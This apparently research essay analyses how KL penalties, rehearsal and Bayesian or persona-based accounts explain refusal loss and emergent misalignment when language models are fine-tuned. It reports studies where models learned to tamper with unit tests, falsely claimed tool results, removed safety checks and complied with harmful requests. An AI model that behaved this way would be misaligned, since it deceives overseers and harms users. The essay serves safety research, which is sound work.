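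Azarbal and colleagues compared these two approaches on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behavior makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on other subjects, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses. Mixing the examples into SFT slightly reduced good behavior outside medicine. Giving them more weight helped but interfered with learning the medical task. The two best methods they tried were a KL penalty computed on the same examples and preference training on pairs of good and bad responses.

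Why would the same examples work so much better with a penalty? In a discussion under *Selective Generalization*, one of the researchers points out that the model hadn't written the example responses, so SFT taught it the habits of a particular dataset. Some responses weren't very good either, only better than the alternative they came with. The difference would mostly disappear if the responses came from the reference model, because

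$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[-\log\pi(y|x)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) + \text{constant}.$$

The left side is the SFT loss on the reference model's own responses. Minimizing it therefore minimizes the KL divergence with its arguments swapped.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, using several defenses. Their KL penalty covered only the training data. For other defenses they added 5% of examples from a general collection of harmless requests. The table averages their results over the four datasets. "In the training domain" measures how well the model learned the narrow, bad task, so a high figure there means the defense didn't block learning.

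| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, in the training domain | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Random outside examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Outside prompts, original model's own responses | 1.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |
| Selected outside examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

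The fourth row is the best evidence here for the diagnosis. By the identity above, the method in that row amounts to a swapped KL penalty on prompts outside the task, and it removed about 90% of the general misalignment without slowing learning of the task. The penalty on the training data removed slightly more misalignment but nearly halved what the model learned, as we would expect from the two-prompt example.

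For the last row of the table, the researchers chose examples whose responses were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the original one. They excluded refusals because including them had made the model answer incoherently, so the table gives no direct evidence about refusals. Each result comes from a single run.

Kaczér and colleagues also summarize work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) on why bad behavior spreads. Becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller weight change than becoming misaligned in only one domain, and the result is more stable. Likewise, in the example, the weight change that leaves the harmful prompt alone is 15% longer than the one that doesn't. Soligo and colleagues found that a KL penalty suppressed the spread, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back. In the example, harmful compliance similarly rises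 to 18% if a developer holds the refusal in place until the training prompt reaches logit 5, then drops the harmful prompt from the penalty and continues training to logit 10.

Measures of emergent misalignment are rather fragile. Kaczér and colleagues count a coherent answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 out of 100, while Azarbal and colleagues use a threshold of 80. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold can substantially change the results for the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but that differences in response length explained most of the effect. The rankings above are more reliable than the exact percentages.

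### When rehearsal increases divergence

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, measured divergence on outside prompts directly. Their method chooses SFT examples that should improve a target task while keeping the model close to its starting point on a set of reference prompts. If g is the gradient of the target loss and F_R is the Fisher information on the reference prompts, the ideal small update points along

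$$-(F_R + \alpha I)^{-1} g,$$

where I is the identity matrix and a smaller α gives more protection. In the two-prompt example, as α approaches zero this direction becomes φ − 0.5φ′, which is the exact solution again, up to its length.

In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on programming examples, with StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, as the reference. They also tried rehearsal, mixing StereoSet examples into data chosen by three other selection methods. The table gives the KL divergence on held-out StereoSet prompts. (The figures without rehearsal come from a separate comparison using the same model and selection budget.)

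| Selection method | No rehearsal | 10% rehearsal | 20% rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR | 0.0110 | 0.0190 | 0.0223 |
| LESS | 0.0098 | 0.0152 | 0.0181 |
| Prismatic | 0.0129 | 0.0197 | 0.0230 |

Rehearsal made the model drift further on the kind of prompt it was meant to protect, probably because the examples contained equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, while the starting model preferred the stereotyped one on 64.9% of prompts. Training on balanced examples teaches the model a different distribution from its own. Refusals written by people or by another model could cause the same drift, although a developer who cares only about the refusal rate may not mind.

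A KL penalty on reference prompts did lower the divergence. In a second experiment the target was medical exam questions, and the reference prompts came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

| Selection method | KL penalty on reference prompts | Medical accuracy | Reference score | Held-out KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR | None | +3.6 points | −8.1 points | 4.21 |
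| SAFE-DRIFT | None | +3.4 points | −3.5 points | 4.00 |
| Prismatic | Coefficient 1 | +3.0 points | +0.9 points | 1.53 |
| LESS | Coefficient 0.1 | +2.1 points | +0.7 points | 1.97 |

The rows differ in selection method as well as penalty, so they don't isolate the penalty's effect. But within LESS and Prismatic, divergence was consistently lower at larger coefficients. SAFE-DRIFT did better than rehearsal in the first experiment, but here the penalized methods kept the model much closer to its starting point and lost little medical accuracy.

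Jung and colleagues also varied which tests they used as references. When they left out BBQ, their method still raised BBQ accuracy by 4.6 points, while random selection lowered it by 4.9. TruthfulQA scores fell by 9 to 11 points whether or not that test was among the references. They caution that their analysis assumes small updates and may not hold for reinforcement learning, where the policy can move much further.

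### Reinforcement learning with safety prompts

Kaczér and colleagues ran one small test with GRPO, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. GRPO alone raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. When they alternated GRPO with SFT batches of harmless general requests, accuracy reached 91.3% with 5% of this outside data and 93.7% with 20%. With a KL penalty on the mathematics problems (β = 0.1), accuracy reached 87.7%. Outside prompts apparently needn't slow capability training, but the researchers didn't report how safe these models were.

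Studies that put harmful prompts into reinforcement learning usually reward safe responses instead of giving a flat reward. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses GRPO on harmful and harmless prompts together. A moderation tool scores responses to the harmful prompts, and a model of human preferences scores responses to the harmless ones. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), a model scored 49.2% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, before safety training, 49.7% after reinforcement learning for safety, and 47.5% after SFT for safety. These results suggest that safety and reasoning training can coexist, but they don't show how a flat reward with a KL penalty would affect refusals. No published RLVR experiment appears to test this.

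A safety reward provides a signal from the first update, before the model has drifted. But when all the responses in a group are refusals, their rewards are equal and GRPO again has only the KL term. The safety reward also changes the target. In the two-prompt example, a reward of 1 for refusing moves the harmful prompt's best logit from −4 to −14, and the weight change becomes 20φ − 20φ′.

That can cause over-refusal. For example, if a harmless prompt has an overlap of 0.5 with the harmful prompt and none with the training prompt, training with the safety reward lowers the policy's rate of answering it from 98% to 0.2%. Even with the flat reward, the rate falls to 66%, because the weights still move against φ′. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) guards against this by including harmless prompts on which a refusal gets no reward. A developer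 using flat rewards could similarly compute the KL penalty on harmless prompts.

### The costs

Adding harmful prompts takes little extra computation. The developer has to generate responses to them and run the reference model on those responses, so making 5% of the prompts harmful adds roughly 5% to the work, or less if most responses are short refusals. Choosing good prompts takes more computation. To select their examples, Kaczér and colleagues had to train several misaligned models and score the whole collection with each one, though a provider can reuse the scores in later runs.

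Learning can slow down when the task overlaps with the refusals. If each update leaves the harmful prompt's logit exactly unchanged, a step in the example makes 75% as much progress on the training prompt as an unrestricted step. With an overlap of 0.9, it makes 19% as much.

For developers who don't have the prompts that produced the original behavior, Luo and colleagues propose a substitute penalty that needs only earlier copies of the model. The method finds the weights that changed most during previous training and penalizes further changes to them. On a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on five tasks in turn, average final accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for the best competing method and 56.2% when randomly chosen weights were protected instead. Someone with both the safety-trained model and its predecessor could try using this method to preserve refusals, but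 Luo and colleagues tested only task accuracy.

A KL penalty also preserves the reference model's faults. In the StereoSet experiment, success meant leaving the starting model's preference for stereotypes unchanged. The penalty would have worked against the improvements that Elcock and colleagues saw in their larger Llama model, such as better refusal of jailbreaks. If the reference model complies with a certain jailbreak 40% of the time and the reward is the same for every response, the penalty pushes the trained model to comply 40% of the time too.

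## The KL penalty read as Bayesian inference

A KL penalty keeps whatever the reference model does, good or bad, unless the reward favors a change. Bayesian inference treats beliefs the same way. It starts with a prior probability for each possibility and changes those probabilities only as far as the evidence requires. The match is mathematically exact, so the question about refusals becomes whether a correct answer to an algebra problem is evidence about how the model should respond to a request for malware. That depends on whether responses to different prompts have a common cause. The usual objective is based on the assumption that they don't, but some experiments suggest they do.

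### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the closed-form optimum as the posterior, the belief after the update. To make exp(r/β) a proper probability, they introduce a yes-or-no variable O, which equals 1 when the model is optimal for the reward. Their formulas leave out the prompt and consider only the response y:

$$P(O=1\,|\,y) = \exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

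The Bayesian reading treats exp(r/β) as a likelihood. A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward r must be zero or negative. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward ensures this without changing the optimum. Bayes' rule then multiplies each response's prior probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, which gives the closed-form optimum.

In the earlier example, the reference model solves a mathematics problem 20% of the time, and β = 0.5. Subtracting 1 from each reward gives a correct answer a reward of 0 and a wrong one −1, so the probability that O = 1 is 1 for a correct answer and exp(−2), or about 0.135, for a wrong one. The posterior probability of a correct answer is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135), or about 65%, as before. A smaller β makes the evidence stronger. As β approaches zero, the update approaches the one we would make if we knew the answer was correct.

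Training approximates this posterior by variational inference, which means finding the member of a family of distributions that is closest to a target. Here the target is the closed-form optimum, and maximizing the penalized objective is the same as minimizing the policy's divergence from it.

Korbak and colleagues wanted to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses, even if the reward is perfect. They also note that maximizing reward without a penalty makes text degenerate, while some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that the good results come from minimizing the divergence. Their point about degenerate text is weaker now that many developers run RLVR without a penalty and report no such problem, but the equivalence with Bayesian inference doesn't depend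 on it.

### Choosing the target and reaching it

The Bayesian view separates modeling, which is choosing a target distribution, from inference, which is sampling from that distribution or something close to it. Korbak and colleagues note that either step can fail, since the target distribution may not reflect what people want and the approximation to it may be inaccurate.

A stray format bonus that favors compliance is a modeling error. It makes the target itself comply too often, so better inference makes the problem worse. Stopping before the optimum and using a network that can't represent the target are both inference errors.

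Fine-tuning is only one method of inference. For a chatbot that must never curse, Korbak and colleagues define the target distribution as the reference model's distribution with every cursing response removed. A developer can train the model to approximate this target, or can leave the model unchanged and resample whenever a response contains a curse.

Hwang and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the second approach for models that act over many steps. Their method runs several attempts in parallel while keeping the model's weights fixed. At intervals it uses a separate network's predictions of future reward to drop some of the less promising attempts and copy the better ones. If the predictions are exact, the results approach the posterior as the number of attempts grows. On a flat-reward prompt every attempt would have equal weight, so the responses would still follow the reference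 distribution.

The posterior that RLVR aims for therefore doesn't require any loss of refusals on such prompts. (The prediction network could still make mistakes on unfamiliar prompts and favor compliance there. Hwang and colleagues tested their method on simulated shopping, science experiments and crafting, where refusals don't come up.)

### Drift as an inference error

The original formulas contain no prompts, so applying them to a chatbot requires deciding how to include prompts. The simplest choice is to give each prompt its own prior, evidence and posterior. If the reward is the same for every response to a prompt, then O = 1 is equally probable given any response, and the posterior equals the prior. Any fall in refusals on that prompt is therefore an error of inference, because no evidence supports it.

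The error arises because one network has to approximate all the posteriors. Statisticians call this amortized inference. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) describes it as learning a single mapping that predicts the solution for each case, instead of running a separate optimization for each. This saves a great deal of computation. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) explicitly fine-tune language models to do this, so that they can sample from posteriors that would take too much computation to calculate directly.

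Sharing one mapping has a cost, the amortization gap. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the total error into two parts, which for a policy with weights θ are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*) = \underbrace{\min_{\theta'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta'}\|\pi^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*) - \min_{\theta'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta'}\|\pi^*)}_{\text{amortization gap}},$$

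with all the distributions taken at one prompt. The approximation gap is the error that would remain if the network had only that prompt to deal with. On a flat-reward prompt it is zero, because the starting weights already give the right distribution. All of the drift there is amortization gap. In the earlier example with one training prompt and one harmful prompt, it comes to 2.36 nats at β = 0.1.

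Amortized inference normally involves a compromise among the cases in the training set. A harmful prompt that is absent from training doesn't affect that compromise, so nothing in the objective keeps the network's approximation close to the posterior on that prompt. On this reading, the obvious fix is to compute the penalty on harmful prompts, which trains the network on cases it has been getting wrong.

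However, suppose training on some algebra problems makes the model better at another one that it never saw. No grader scored responses to that problem, so if we treat its reward as flat, its posterior equals its prior, and the improvement is an inference error under this reading too. We could answer that the training problems are a sample from a larger collection, and that the unseen problem has a reward that nobody computed. That is reasonable, but it means developers want some evidence to carry over from one prompt to another.

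### Drift as a correct update

Evidence from responses to one prompt can validly inform predictions about another when the responses to both share a hidden cause. One possible hidden cause is the character the model portrays. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, and it predicts that text better if it can infer from the opening lines what sort of person is writing.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of training on a response, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training should then make the Assistant more like that character, even on unrelated prompts.

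A small example has two characters, one careful and one careless. Safety training has left a 5% probability that the Assistant is the careless one. On programming tasks with weak tests, the careless character takes shortcuts, so it gives a rewarded answer 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the careful one. The careless character complies with 60% of harmful prompts and the careful one with 1%. The Assistant therefore starts out complying with 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 4%, of harmful prompts.

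Suppose the same character answers every prompt, and we learn that it gave a rewarded answer to one programming task. A careless character is four times as likely to give such an answer as a careful one, so the odds that the character is careless rise from 5:95 to 20:95. Each further rewarded answer multiplies the odds by four.

| Rewarded answers observed | Probability of careless character | Harmful compliance | Chance of a rewarded answer on a new task |
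|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4% | 23% |
| 1 | 17% | 11% | 30% |
| 2 | 46% | 28% | 47% |
| 3 | 77% | 46% | 66% |
| 5 | 98% | 59% | 79% |

Harmful prompts enter this calculation only at the end, and no grader rewards compliance. The rise from 4% to 46% follows from Bayes' rule if the two characters are as described. The last column rises for the same reason, so the same update both improves performance on new tasks and reduces refusals.

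If both characters earn the reward equally often, harmful compliance stays at 4% however many rewarded answers we observe. If the careful character earns it 80% of the time and the careless one 20%, a single rewarded answer lowers compliance to 1.8%. Under this model, capability training weakens refusals only when the character who refuses less is more likely to produce the rewarded answers.

The result also depends on which other characters the prior includes. We can add a third character, with a 5% prior, that is as careful as the first but more skilled and earns the reward 80% of the time. Harmful compliance after three rewarded answers is then 27%, because skill now explains the successes as well as carelessness does. For ordinary mathematics, skill is by far the more natural explanation of a correct answer, which would explain the small drift in most RLVR experiments.

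*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) raises the same difficulty about training for helpfulness. High reward could mean that the text comes from a very helpful AI or from an AI pretending to be helpful. Both explanations fit the reward, so which one training selects depends on the prior and on how the network learns.

A KL penalty on the programming tasks would slow this update without stopping it. With a coefficient β, each task multiplies the odds of carelessness by

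$$\frac{0.2+0.8\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.8+0.2\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

which is close to 4 at small β and 1.77 at β = 1. Three tasks at β = 1 raise harmful compliance to 14% instead of 46%, but ten tasks raise it to 56%. Capability training often uses thousands.

### What the standard objective assumes

The objective used in practice corresponds to separate posteriors. Consider the reference model's responses to n prompts in n separate conversations. With fixed weights, the response in one conversation has no effect on the others, so the probability of the whole set is a product:

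$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \prod_{i=1}^n \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i|x_i).$$

Multiplying this prior by exp(r/β) for each response gives another product. Reward on the first prompt changes the first factor and leaves the rest alone. The shared-character model has a different prior:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \sum_c P(c)\prod_{i=1}^n \pi_c(y_i|x_i).$$

Here c is the character, which stays the same in every conversation. The sum over characters makes the responses to different prompts dependent, because a response to one prompt is evidence about c, and c affects the responses to the others.

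Both priors can give the same distribution on every prompt. In the example, both give 4% compliance on harmful prompts and 23% success on programming tasks. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model one prompt at a time, so it can't distinguish the two priors. If a harmful prompt were in training with flat reward, the objective would penalize the move from 4% to 46% compliance as a divergence of 0.83 nats, even though that move is correct under the shared-character model.

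This also suggests how two models with the same refusal rate could differ in how easily that rate drops. One might refuse 96% of the time because every plausible character complies 4% of the time, while the other might have a small chance of being a character who complies freely. Ordinary refusal tests can't distinguish the two, but the same evidence about character would change only the second model's refusal rate. Lu and colleagues found such a difference in robustness between two copies of one model, though they didn't test this explanation.

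The remedy depends on why the model drifts. If drift is an inference error, adding harmful prompts to the penalty corrects it. If drift comes from a change of character, the expanded penalty may restore refusals but leave the character's other habits, such as lying about its work, in place. Changing what the training tasks imply about the character would then be better.

### Evidence from emergent misalignment

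The best evidence for a shared trait comes from models trained to do something bad in a narrow area. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code, or inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. Models trained in several of these areas also became malicious or recommended crimes when asked unrelated questions. A reward is one number per response, which seems too little information to teach a new personality. Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had.

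They looked for it in GPT-4o, after fine-tuning copies of it on bad advice or insecure code. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, gave them 2.1 million candidates. They picked the features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning and tested the effect of adding or subtracting each one. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

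Other details fit the idea that training selects a character. Models trained on obviously bad advice, which a satirist might write, had more activity in sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice. In their chains of thought, some of the o3-mini models also referred to a "bad boy" persona or to characters from well-known jailbreaks.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. But Wang and colleagues found almost no misalignment after training on wrong answers written by people, once they excluded models that had become incoherent. This result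 is consistent with the shared-character reading, because honest mistakes are weak evidence of malice, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this more directly. It contrasts two accounts of how misalignment becomes broad, an accumulation account and an inference account in which the model revises its estimate of the kind of author it is portraying. The experiment identified a few directions in the model's internal activity that represent personas and existed before fine-tuning. Removing activity along those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same directions from the gradients, which blocks the corresponding part of the weight update, left it at 26.6%.

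The same work found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects made broad misalignment worse. A hidden-trait model predicts this, because bad advice about cars alone could come from someone who is careless only about cars. Suppose the prior is 80% for a careful character, 5% for one that is careless about everything, and 5% each for one careless only about cars, one only about medicine and one only about law. A character gives bad answers 80% of the time in areas where it is careless and 20% of the time elsewhere. The probability of general carelessness is then 44% after three bad answers about cars, but 70% after one bad answer in each of the three areas.

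Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, ran a control in which the training prompts presented the insecure code as material for a security course, and the misalignment largely disappeared. Marks and colleagues describe a related technique, inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behavior. A careful programmer will write insecure code when a teacher asks for it, so the code is then only weak evidence about the programmer's character. In the two-character example, this lowers the ratio from 4 toward 1.

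### When models learn to cheat

Reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader, is a more realistic worry than developers deliberately rewarding bad advice. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that learned to tamper with unit tests on programming tasks and did so about 80% of the time by the end of training. A second version, trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader, almost never tried to tamper with the tests.

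Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it couldn't use and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern after SFT on examples of cheating, and its toxic persona feature became more active even though its misalignment score was still zero. A developer who ran only the main test, or measured only refusals, would have missed these changes.

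Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), trained open models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. On average, the misalignment rate was highest when the prompt asked the model to hack, the reverse of what inoculation prompting should produce. Most of the rates were low and the error bars were wide, so this result is more a reason for caution than a refutation.

Comparisons with and without a KL penalty are rare. In follow-up runs, UK AISI found about three times as much misalignment in models whose written reasoning matched their cheating. This held both without a penalty and with a penalty plus a reward for such a match, so the presence of a penalty did not alone determine how far the cheating generalized. These runs measured misalignment after cheating, so they don't show how a penalty affects refusals after honest mathematics training.

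In experiments on bad advice, Kaczér and colleagues found that a penalty on the training data reduced general misalignment but also slowed learning, which is consistent with either reading. They also found that a penalty made it much harder to learn a harmless task that differed from what the model would normally do. In Bayesian terms, a response that is very unlikely under the prior needs stronger evidence.

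### Where the Bayesian account strains

The equivalence describes the optimum of the objective, not how training gets there. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) separates two claims that are easily confused. The first is that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty implements conditioning in the limit. The second, stronger claim is that the models people train in practice are best understood as the original model conditioned on something. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis.

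Hubinger and colleagues think the stronger claim is plausible but uncertain. A model that predicts goal-directed people must contain some machinery for pursuing goals, and training might lead the model to use that machinery directly and discard the rest of the prediction. In the original paper, Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge a smaller gap in the Bayesian view, which doesn't yet explain why reward in earlier RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

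A second problem is that the effects of fine-tuning examples don't seem to add up as Bayes' rule requires. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. Misalignment almost vanished within 35 updates of four examples each. For 140 secure programs to cancel 6,000 insecure ones under Bayes' rule, each would have to carry about 43 times as much evidence, which is hard to believe. Ordinary training explains the result more easily, since examples that the model already predicts well barely change the weights, and recent examples can undo the effect of older ones.

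The same problem arises with small biases. If each of 1,000 training tasks favored a careless character by only 1.01 to 1, the combined odds would grow by a factor of about 21,000, and a 5% prior would become 99.9%. RLVR runs on thousands of problems generally don't show such a large shift. Perhaps correct mathematics isn't evidence of carelessness, or perhaps models don't add up weak evidence in this way.

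Some drift is also hard to attribute to character. Both of Lu and colleagues' models refused less after learning to find greatest common divisors, and it's difficult to see what a correct divisor reveals about someone's willingness to help with a crime. The training may have favored a character who answers every question, including harmful ones, but we can explain anything if we choose the character after seeing the result.

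Fine-tuning may also damage the set of characters itself. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers in different roles before and after training on harmful data. After training, the ratings were more extreme and varied more when the same role got the same question again. In a large Qwen model, the internal representations of different personas also varied along fewer dimensions. A Bayesian update changes the probability of each hypothesis but not the hypotheses themselves, so this looks more like interference than a Bayesian update.

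*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character fully explains what the language model does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They also warn that the representations carried over from pretraining may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence look more favorable than it is.

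### Telling the two readings apart

The gradient formula for interference between prompts holds for any sufficiently small update, whatever the network represents. If a model does infer a character, that inference has to appear in the formula as overlap between the gradients for different prompts. Finding such overlap, or finding a persona feature, therefore can't refute either the shared-character reading or interference. A persona account may just redescribe the overlap. It adds something only if we can use it to predict, before training, which tasks will weaken refusals and by how much.

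A developer could make such predictions by prompting the reference model to play several characters, then measuring how often each one earns the reward on the training tasks and how often it complies with harmful prompts. Bayes' rule then gives a predicted change in refusals, as in the two-character table. The characters' prior probabilities are harder to measure, but the direction of the change depends mostly on the success rates. A useful comparison would be a prediction based only on how closely the training prompts resemble harmful ones in wording and subject.

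Tasks where the two predictions disagree would be the most informative. Fixing security holes uses much of the same vocabulary as attacking a system, so resemblance suggests that training on it would make the model more willing to answer harmful requests. The character account predicts more refusals if careful characters do this work better. Word puzzles look nothing like harmful requests, so resemblance suggests little change, but a grader that rewards guessing might favor a careless character, in which case the character account predicts fewer refusals. The runs would need the same β and similar gains in reward. Some should include honest mathematics, where the character account predicts no change if careful and careless characters succeed equally often.

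In the two-character model, harmful compliance can't rise above 60%, the careless character's rate, however long training lasts. But in the earlier example with shared weights and no characters, it approaches 100% as β shrinks.

The most direct experiment would repeat the persona-subspace intervention on capability training. A developer would take a run known to weaken refusals, such as the one on greatest common divisors, and remove the persona directions from the model's activations throughout training. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. If the model still learned the task and kept refusing harmful requests, that would be good evidence that refusals had weakened in the original run because the model's character changed. If refusals fell as much as they did without the intervention, changing what the tasks imply about the character would probably not help, and the developer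 would do better to compute the KL penalty on harmful prompts.
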